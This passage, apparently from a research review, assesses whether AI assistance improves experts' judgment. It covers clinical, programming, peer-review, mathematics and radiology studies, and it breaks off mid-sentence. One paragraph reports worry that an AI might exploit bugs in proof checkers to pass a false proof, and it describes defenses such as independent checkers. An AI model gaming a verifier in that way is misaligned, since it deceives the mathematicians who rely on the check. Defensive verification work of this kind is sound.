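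Few trials have tested that. The Kenyan trial that Ranji cites, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), is one of the largest. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Their caregivers were 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors. A randomly chosen half of the officers worked with an AI that checked their notes and warned them about possible mistakes.

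Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the estimated difference was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Reviewers who read 2,000 of the records judged that clinical officers with AI were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

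The effect on patients may have been weak partly because the clinical officers often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and rated 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of these cases and partly in another 57 percent.

Most patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician decides, so better judgment would change few outcomes. Studies that use written cases avoid this problem by including only patients who are hard to diagnose, but they then exaggerate how much AI would help at an ordinary clinic. According to Agweyu and colleagues, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. MASAI was about that size, but no trial of a language model has been nearly as large.

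## Do experienced programmers gain quality or only time?

The medical trials mostly scored the quality of the doctors' answers, while most studies of programmers measure how long a task took or how much code it produced. These studies suggest that AI saved experienced programmers little or no time in early 2025 and probably saves them time now, though nobody has a good measurement of how much. There is less evidence on quality, and none of it shows that the best programmers write better code with AI than they could have written alone.

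### A trial on programmers' own projects

In early experiments, AI assistance saved programmers a lot of time on artificial tasks. In one, programmers with an AI assistant built a simple web server 56 percent faster than those without one. But few programmers spend their workdays building servers that simple, and the AI's training data probably included many similar ones.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested AI on real work. They recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

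Each developer listed tasks that the project needed anyway, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on corrections after a colleague reviewed the code. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

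Other field studies had counted lines of code or finished changes. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write longer code or people may split a job into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a cut of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

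Sixteen developers is a small sample. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyzes the result, assuming that such trials vary as much as trials in medicine and economics, and estimates a 66 to 79 percent chance that the slowdown is real. The gap between how fast the developers felt they worked and how fast they actually worked is harder to dismiss, because even at the favorable end of the trial's confidence interval, AI saved them no time.

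Becker and colleagues looked into 20 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said AI did worse in such code.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.
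- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

The researchers found evidence against six other explanations, including that developers were struggling with an unfamiliar editor or using outdated models. The other nine remain unclear, and the trial was too small to confirm any single cause.

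METR's study also wasn't a good test of whether AI improves code, because developers worked until the code met their project's high standards, with or without AI. The code they submitted looked similar in quality in both conditions, and they spent about as long on corrections after review. So the extra hours spent with AI don't seem to have improved the code, at least not in any way METR could detect.

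### Why the follow-up couldn't measure the gain

METR started a larger version in August 2025, when many programmers were switching to *agents*, AI systems that can edit files, run programs and fix their own mistakes with little supervision. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR reported that AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for returning developers (with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent for new ones (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

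Developers who took part had to accept that they would be randomly barred from using AI on about half of their tasks. Some refused to join, probably those who expected the most from AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take a person twenty.

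Here is an invented developer who has ten tasks to do and holds back four of them:

| | Tasks | Hours each by hand | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted to the study | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Held back | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI would cut her total time from 50 hours to 31, a saving of 38 percent. The study measures only the first row, where the saving is 10 percent. The coin flip makes the comparison fair among the tasks she submits, but it can't correct for those she doesn't submit, and a larger study would have the same problem.

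Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they tended to abandon the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. Developers found it hard to say how long a task took when they had worked on something else while an agent ran. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

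An outside analysis of the data offers some support for METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a time saving of 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5 percent on the others. These figures are only suggestive, because TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly for the large difference it produced. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favorable ones in the data, TFD estimated an overall saving of about 20 percent. Even that could be too low if the missing tasks were like the one that takes two hours instead of twenty.

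METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study shows how much a better model helps, but it didn't compare either group with unaided experts.

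### More speed than value

A programmer can be much faster at everything she does with AI and still not get much more done that matters. This happens when she uses AI to do work that wouldn't have been worth doing without it, which is called *task substitution*.

In a May 2026 note, METR gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half changing code. Each document or code change takes her an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and she still divides her day equally, so she finishes four documents and eight code changes. That would have taken 12 hours by hand, so she looks 50 percent faster. But her original four documents and four code changes now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of only 33 percent. If she chooses her tasks sensibly, the gain in the value of her work is between these two figures. It is 41 percent under one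 formula METR uses, the square root of documents times code changes.

The gap grows as AI speeds up some tasks more than others. If a code change used to take a researcher five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67 percent on her old work and 200 percent on her new work, while the value of her work rises by 124 percent. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks", such as building a polished interactive dashboard for data that the researcher could have checked with a simple chart.

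Programmers themselves seem to notice that AI increases their speed more than the value of their work. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

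Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could find public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Respondents recalled that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial's developers were taking longer with AI but thought they were saving time.

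Records of actual work have the same problem with substitution. METR had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for work that seven METR staff did with Claude Code, an AI agent, in January 2026. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had spent, depending on the person. But one employee who reviewed eight finished tasks judged that about half would never have been done without AI. Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent. The share of their working days with output worth more than 24 hours of unaided effort rose from 2 percent in spring 2025 to 8 percent a year later. Both groups treat their estimates as upper limits on the benefit.

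The largest claims come from the AI companies. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the effect on research output. In the simplest of his models, if coding took up a share *β* of researchers' time before AI, and they now produce *M* times as much code, their research output rises by a factor of *M*^*β*. If *β* is one half, producing eight times as much code raises research output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

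Kwa's best guess for the gain is about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same thing, the gain falls to around 2. It could be lower if researchers write a lot of code that is barely useful. Others at METR disagree with the note's assumptions. Kwa also quotes an April 2026 Anthropic document that describes the company's acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment," which is close to saying that AI adds speed but doesn't raise the ceiling.

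METR later examined Anthropic for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

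### Junior and senior programmers

Studies disagree about which programmers gain most. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarizes three field experiments in which Cui and colleagues tested AI assistants with 4,867 developers at companies. Those who had AI completed 26 percent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more, as in the studies of office work.

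Daniotti and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science*. They trained a program to recognize functions (small self-contained blocks of code) written by AI, and ran it on more than 30 million contributions to open-source Python projects. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 percent of the functions in contributions from the United States. They also compared each American developer's output across quarters. An increase in AI-written functions from zero to 29 percent was associated with 3.6 percent more contributions overall and 6.2 percent more among senior developers. Early-career developers showed no significant gain, even though they used AI more.

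Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI's code and spot its mistakes. Those who used AI also tried more new combinations of software libraries, which are ready-made code for purposes such as graphics or databases. AI may therefore have helped them work in unfamiliar areas.

The company experiments are better evidence that AI caused the difference, because in the *Science* study a developer might have used more AI in a quarter when she was coding more anyway. The settings also differ. A junior employee usually gets a task from someone who has already decided what needs doing, while a newcomer to an open-source project may have to work that out alone. That would make AI-written code more useful to the employee, but neither study tested this explanation. Both count output, so neither can show who wrote better code.

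The METR trial seems to conflict with the finding that senior developers gain, since all of its developers were experienced and AI slowed them down. But programming skill, which helps someone judge what the AI wrote, is different from detailed knowledge of one project. A developer who already knows exactly which lines to change has little to gain from a suggestion and still has to read it.

### What happens to the code

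The best evidence on quality comes from *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomized trial that tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other developers to work on. One group of developers added to a program with or without AI, and a second group then extended the result without AI. The trial found no reliable difference in how efficiently the second group worked or in the quality of the code they produced. Code from habitual AI users was somewhat better, and stayed better after another developer changed it. The first developer's skill in Java, the language used in the trial, mattered even more. The trial tested AI assistants, not the newer agents.

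Over longer periods the results look worse. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) followed open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Developers added about 29 percent more lines of code on average, but the gain in speed was significant only in the first two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30 percent and code complexity by 42 percent, and both increases persisted. More code tends to bring more warnings even at the same quality, so these figures may exaggerate the decline. The projects also chose to adopt Cursor, and may have been changing in other ways.

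Both findings could be true. A single change made with AI may be as easy to build on as one made by hand, even if hundreds of quick changes make a project harder to understand. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked what happened to flaws introduced by 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 projects, and concluded that AI-written code creates hidden maintenance work. But counting the flaws in AI-written code doesn't show whether people would have left fewer.

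More code also takes longer to review with the same care, so a team already behind on reviews will either fall further behind or start checking less. The blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* argues that this is one reason faster coding hasn't led to faster delivery. It reports that DORA, Google's research program on software teams, links AI use to both more frequent delivery and more instability. That is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if teams wrote more code and checked it less.

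### When the agent writes the whole program

Agents now complete some large tasks with no expert involved. METR and Epoch AI test this with MirrorCode, a set of tasks in which an AI has to reproduce existing software. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of them in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch estimate that the same task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The models they tested could not complete the hardest tasks.

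Reproducing existing software suits agents unusually well because the original program defines what the new one should do. In most projects, someone has to decide how the program should behave and then judge whether the agent's code behaves that way. As agents take over the coding, these become the expert's main jobs.

Current models are weak at this kind of judgment. In November 2026, METR published tests that included designing new ways to evaluate AI. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

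An expert who only specifies the software and reviews the agent's code could still end up with a better program than she could have written. She would have to find the agent's mistakes, perhaps with the help of AI-written critiques, and keep enough skill to recognize them, since engineers can learn less when AI does the coding. She would also need time for the review. If the agent took 14 hours to write a program that would have taken her two months, reading it as carefully as she would read a colleague's could take her longer than 14 hours.

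## Has AI taken leading scientists further than they could go?

In autumn 2026, mathematicians working with AI settled questions that the best people in their field had failed to answer for decades. AI has therefore extended what the field knows. It is much less clear that AI has improved any scientist's own judgment. The few controlled experiments on scientists mostly used older models and ordinary researchers, and showed little improvement.

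In 2025, MIT disowned a much-cited 2024 paper by one of its doctoral students, which had reported that AI helped the best materials scientists most. The paper therefore can't be used as evidence that AI takes leading scientists further than they could go alone.

### Peer review and feedback on drafts

The largest experiment on scientific judgment took place at ICLR 2025, a leading AI conference. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly chose about half of 44,831 peer reviews to receive feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system read the paper and the review, then sent the reviewer private feedback on remarks that were vague, unprofessional or already answered in the paper. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a language model. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer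 changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. But those 100 reviews came from reviewers who had accepted more than 60 percent of the suggestions, so a typical review probably improved much less.

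A clearer review doesn't necessarily contain a better judgment. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to sharpen a reviewer's existing points, not to suggest new ones. Reviewers changed their scores by about the same amount on average with or without the feedback. Papers in the feedback group had an acceptance rate of 32.3 percent, compared with 30.8 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because nobody knows which papers deserved to be accepted. When another AI conference had two committees judge the same papers in 2014, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

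AI can also comment on a paper before reviewers see it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers randomly chose half of 31,020 preprints, papers posted online before peer review, and emailed their authors AI-written feedback. Within a month, the feedback led to about one additional revised version for every 200 papers, a relative increase of 12.55 percent. Among authors with a low h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's papers, the increase was 20.2 percent. Among those with a high h-index, the researchers detected no effect.

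That fits only loosely with the economists' view that AI mostly helps people who aren't at the top. A revision isn't always an improvement, and eminent authors may have ignored the email. Detecting an effect in only one group also doesn't prove that the groups differ.

There is some evidence that AI finds problems that strong scientists have missed in their own work. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes pilots at STOC and ICML 2026, where authors got comments from a Google tool. Among authors with theory papers, 35.4 percent found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. STOC is one of the top conferences in theoretical computer science, so many of these authors were probably very good at checking proofs. But the figure is self-reported, and the pilots can't show how many of the gaps a careful colleague, or another week of work, would have uncovered.

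### Finding errors and judging ideas

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), the economist Abel Brodeur, David Valenta and colleagues tested more directly whether AI helps researchers judge scientific work. They randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce the results of a published social-science study from its data and code, look for errors and propose further tests. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT however they liked, and the rest had to let ChatGPT lead, without reading the article or the code themselves.

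| | Without AI | With ChatGPT | ChatGPT leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant found fewer than half as many major errors (ones that could change a study's conclusions) as teams without it. They weren't detectably faster, although participants later said AI had sped them up. The differences in minor errors could be due to chance.

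The result is surprising because these researchers were clearly better at the task than ChatGPT. In the older experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people who were better than the AI improved, on average, when they used it. Participants in this study said they gave ChatGPT routine jobs, such as writing standard code and locating files. As a result, they may have spent less time reading the original code and missed mistakes they would otherwise have noticed.

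The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the 37 percent doesn't show what AI can do now. A current model would probably find many more of the errors, and a team could improve just by copying the model's list.

AI's ability to produce new ideas is harder to test than its ability to find errors, because even experts are poor at judging an idea before anyone has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend about 100 hours carrying out a research idea from either an expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Beforehand, reviewers had given the AI's ideas an average of 5.4 out of 10 and the experts' ideas 4.6. Once reviewers could see the finished projects, the AI's ideas averaged 3.4 and the experts' 4.0. The final difference could be chance, but scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more. In most cases, the scores before and after were only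 weakly related.

So AI may not improve researchers' ideas even if it makes their proposals look better. But in *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers gave teams that worked with AI about the same scores as teams without it. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, still favored the AI-assisted proposals, which is a reason to distrust studies that have an AI do the grading. The participants were students, and the two kinds of team addressed the same question in only one of 20 cases, so the comparison is rough.

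In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists used an AI assistant to help write a report on the state of research. All of them said it made the work at least twice as fast, and 31 percent said more than ten times. None trusted it fully, and they wrote most of the final report's content themselves. The speedups are their own estimates, since nobody produced a version without AI for comparison, and experienced programmers have badly misjudged how much time AI saved them.

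In an observational study of science as a whole (*Nature*, 2026), Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI have more individual impact but that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics. Scientists who take up AI may have been more ambitious or better funded to begin with, so AI may not be the cause of their greater impact. A researcher can also gain impact without better judgment, by publishing faster or by moving to a question that many others are working on.

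### What Alpöge contributed to the Riemann proof

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 have no control group, but they come close to the clean test of a ceiling, in which unaided experts have unlimited time. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which implies that the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a known formula by much more than √*x*. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

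Alpöge chose the direction. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, number systems in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on a function that equals zero many times over at the same point. That repetition has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude toward a similar situation with whole numbers.

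Claude then supplied much of what was missing. It proposed handling a weighted sum over the primes up to *X* with a chain of about √*X* "theta lifts," operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would serve the same purpose as one repeated zero. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The announcement's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI published a related argument, to November 16.

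Alpöge had hoped to work on this problem since he was a student, and he recognized the OpenAI argument as a weaker form of Stepanov's. But he had mastered little of the advanced theory that the finished proof relies on, and he announced the proof before he fully understood the mathematics around it. He and Claude together went further than any unaided mathematician had, but he couldn't have vouched for the last part of the argument from his own knowledge.

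Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. That may be right about the technical part, but it is less obvious that Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge's direction, or that a less knowledgeable mathematician could have provided that direction. Finding out would require giving several mathematicians the same model and starting ideas, and also letting the model work alone. The Riemann hypothesis can no longer serve as a fair test, because anyone can now look up the proof.

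### When the AI goes first

In other cases, experts did most of their work after the AI found a proof. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* in October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of *n* numbers, the standard methods take about *n*² steps, and many computer scientists had assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that it can be lowered, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof. The exponent is now 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that change alone would save about one percent of the steps, so the result's importance is theoretical. The paper also lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network.

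Strengthening a proof requires understanding it well enough to see where it could prove more. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could evidently judge the argument and improve on it, even though they didn't make the discovery.

Something similar happened with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving three variables, is satisfied. OpenAI released an AI-written refutation in October. Anthropic published its own and reported that a Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

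These simpler proofs may be the best sign so far that an AI discovery can improve experts' own judgment. Researchers who had never found such an algorithm soon produced better explanations of why one exists, much as Go players improved after studying a superhuman program. But a proof is easier to find when you know one exists. AI is also good at shortening proofs, so the simpler versions are evidence of human understanding only to the extent that people wrote them.

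AI has helped mathematicians set records for the rank of elliptic curves, which are equations such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. A curve's rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. This looks more like a gain in speed than a higher ceiling, because Elkies supplied the method and the AI helped apply it. The searches found new curves, but mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

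### How a computer certifies a proof nobody has read

Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months, but other mathematicians were sure within a day that the proof was correct.

A proof in Lean has to spell out every step, down to basic axioms or theorems that Lean has already checked. A small program called the *kernel* tests whether each step follows by a fixed rule. For example, to show that *n*² is even whenever *n* is even, one writes *n* as 2*k*, squares it to get 4*k*², rewrites that as 2 × 2*k*², and notes that this is even by definition. The kernel checks each step separately. These checks don't depend on where the argument is going, so checking the ten-millionth line takes no more insight than checking the first.

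Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) says that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

AI has also made this kind of checking practical for individual researchers. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using a commercial AI model and Lean to verify his own papers. A mathematician who does this can be much surer that a proof is right than she could be after rereading it, although the certainty comes from Lean rather than the AI.

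The kernel could contain a bug. According to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026. Some people began to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked. The main defense is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof of its reliability.

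People used all of these defenses for the Riemann proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Con-leche and one other checker come with proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The volunteers ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

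### What people still have to check

Lean can certify that a proof establishes a statement, but a person has to check that the statement is the one mathematicians meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose someone writes that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. This is false in Lean, though it looks right, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

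That mistake would do little damage, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added a condition that no numbers satisfy, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of it.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Other theorems are much harder to state. The company Axiom recently announced an AI-written formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a large family of algebraic objects. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, also AI-generated. When the Xena blog published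 its post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional cases, called the "sporadic" groups. By far the best evidence that the statement was right was that the AI had proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

People also have to check that the code covers the result in the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 and has since retracted three because of a sign error. None of those three had Lean code. Of the 290 results that came with code, about 38 had code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. A reader who assumed that the Lean files covered the whole paper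 would give the AI's work more credit than the check justifies.

Understanding why a theorem is true takes longer than checking its statement. Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but that inequality still rests on 13 hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. Lean had already certified the proof itself, so the gaps are only in the guide's explanation. On November 25 a 76,000-line version of the proof appeared, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it as well.

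Number theorists can already use the Riemann hypothesis in their own work without understanding the proof, but they need to understand the proof to judge what else its method can do. Alpöge expects the method to settle a still more general version, the Extended Riemann Hypothesis. To say whether that is likely, a number theorist would need to know which steps are essential to the argument. With only the Lean certificate, they would have to take his word for it or wait for another certified proof.

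Researchers could measure whether AI has improved mathematicians' judgment in this sense by having some number theorists study an explanation of the proof. The number theorists would then answer, without AI, which related conjectures the method can prove and where it would fail. A comparison group would answer the same questions after studying something else. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess took a similar test, but without a comparison group.

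## How experts weigh AI advice against their own judgment

Experts sometimes judge worse with AI advice than without it, even though an expert who used the advice correctly should do at least as well on average as she would alone, since she could always ignore it. Research on radiologists suggests that they give the AI's opinion too little weight and treat it as independent evidence even when it largely repeats what they have already seen.

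### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospital. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. Yu and colleagues' study of 140 radiologists used part of the same data.

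The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each possible finding, without reasons. The radiologists also gave probabilities. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. To judge accuracy, the researchers counted a finding as present if five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, gave it an average probability above 50 percent.

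Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. But 33 of them assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments so they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 assessed 50 patients without AI and then again with it. With these two groups, the researchers could see how a radiologist changed her estimate for a particular patient.

The AI, CheXpert, was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved toward the AI's, shrinking the average gap by 18 percent, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Access to clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

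Time pressure can't explain the result, because the radiologists had no time limit. They took just under three minutes per patient, and slightly longer with AI. Ignorance of the AI's quality is also unlikely to explain it, because they had seen 50 examples of its output and a summary of its accuracy before starting, and only 16 percent later said they thought it was inaccurate.

The share of radiologists that CheXpert beat fell from 78 percent to between 43 and 48 percent when Agarwal and colleagues replaced the specialists' verdicts with the average judgment of the other participants. The second standard may favor the participants, since they could share the same mistakes. AI predictions did not improve average accuracy under either standard.

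A formula that combined a radiologist's estimate with the AI's was more accurate than the AI alone. Given a randomly chosen patient with the finding and another without it, the formula assigned a higher probability to the patient with the finding 88 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the AI. AI could therefore have improved most of these radiologists' judgment if they had combined the two estimates as well as the formula did.

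### When the advice helped and when it harmed

The average effect was about zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. The advice also helped radiologists when they were unsure, but made them less accurate when they were already confident that the finding was absent. With AI, 48 percent of the radiologists did better.

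Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined which radiologists benefited from AI, using all 227 radiologists and 15 findings. Their average accuracy was 90.1 percent without AI and 90.6 percent with it. Yu and colleagues had found that unaided accuracy didn't predict who benefited. But Martin found that among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally closely, those with higher unaided accuracy gained less. The estimates imply roughly no gain for a radiologist one standard deviation more accurate than average.

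That supports the economists' view that AI does little for the best, though all of these effects are smaller than a percentage point. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with more realistic confidence gained more. This second result is less certain because it was not statistically significant under two other measures of how realistic their confidence was.

### How to combine two opinions

The correct way to combine opinions is easiest to see in odds. Suppose a radiologist starts at even odds that a patient has pneumonia, and the X-ray alone moves her to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. An AI that also starts at even odds arrives at 4 to 1. If the two opinions rest on separate evidence, she should multiply the odds, which gives 12 to 1, or 92 percent.

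But suppose both opinions rest largely on the same shadow in the left lung. The AI then adds little that she doesn't already know, and the correct odds may be only 5 to 1, or 83 percent. In that case, she should multiply her odds by 5/3, because multiplying by 4 would count the shadow twice.

Agarwal and colleagues describe what radiologists actually do with two weights, *b* and *d*:

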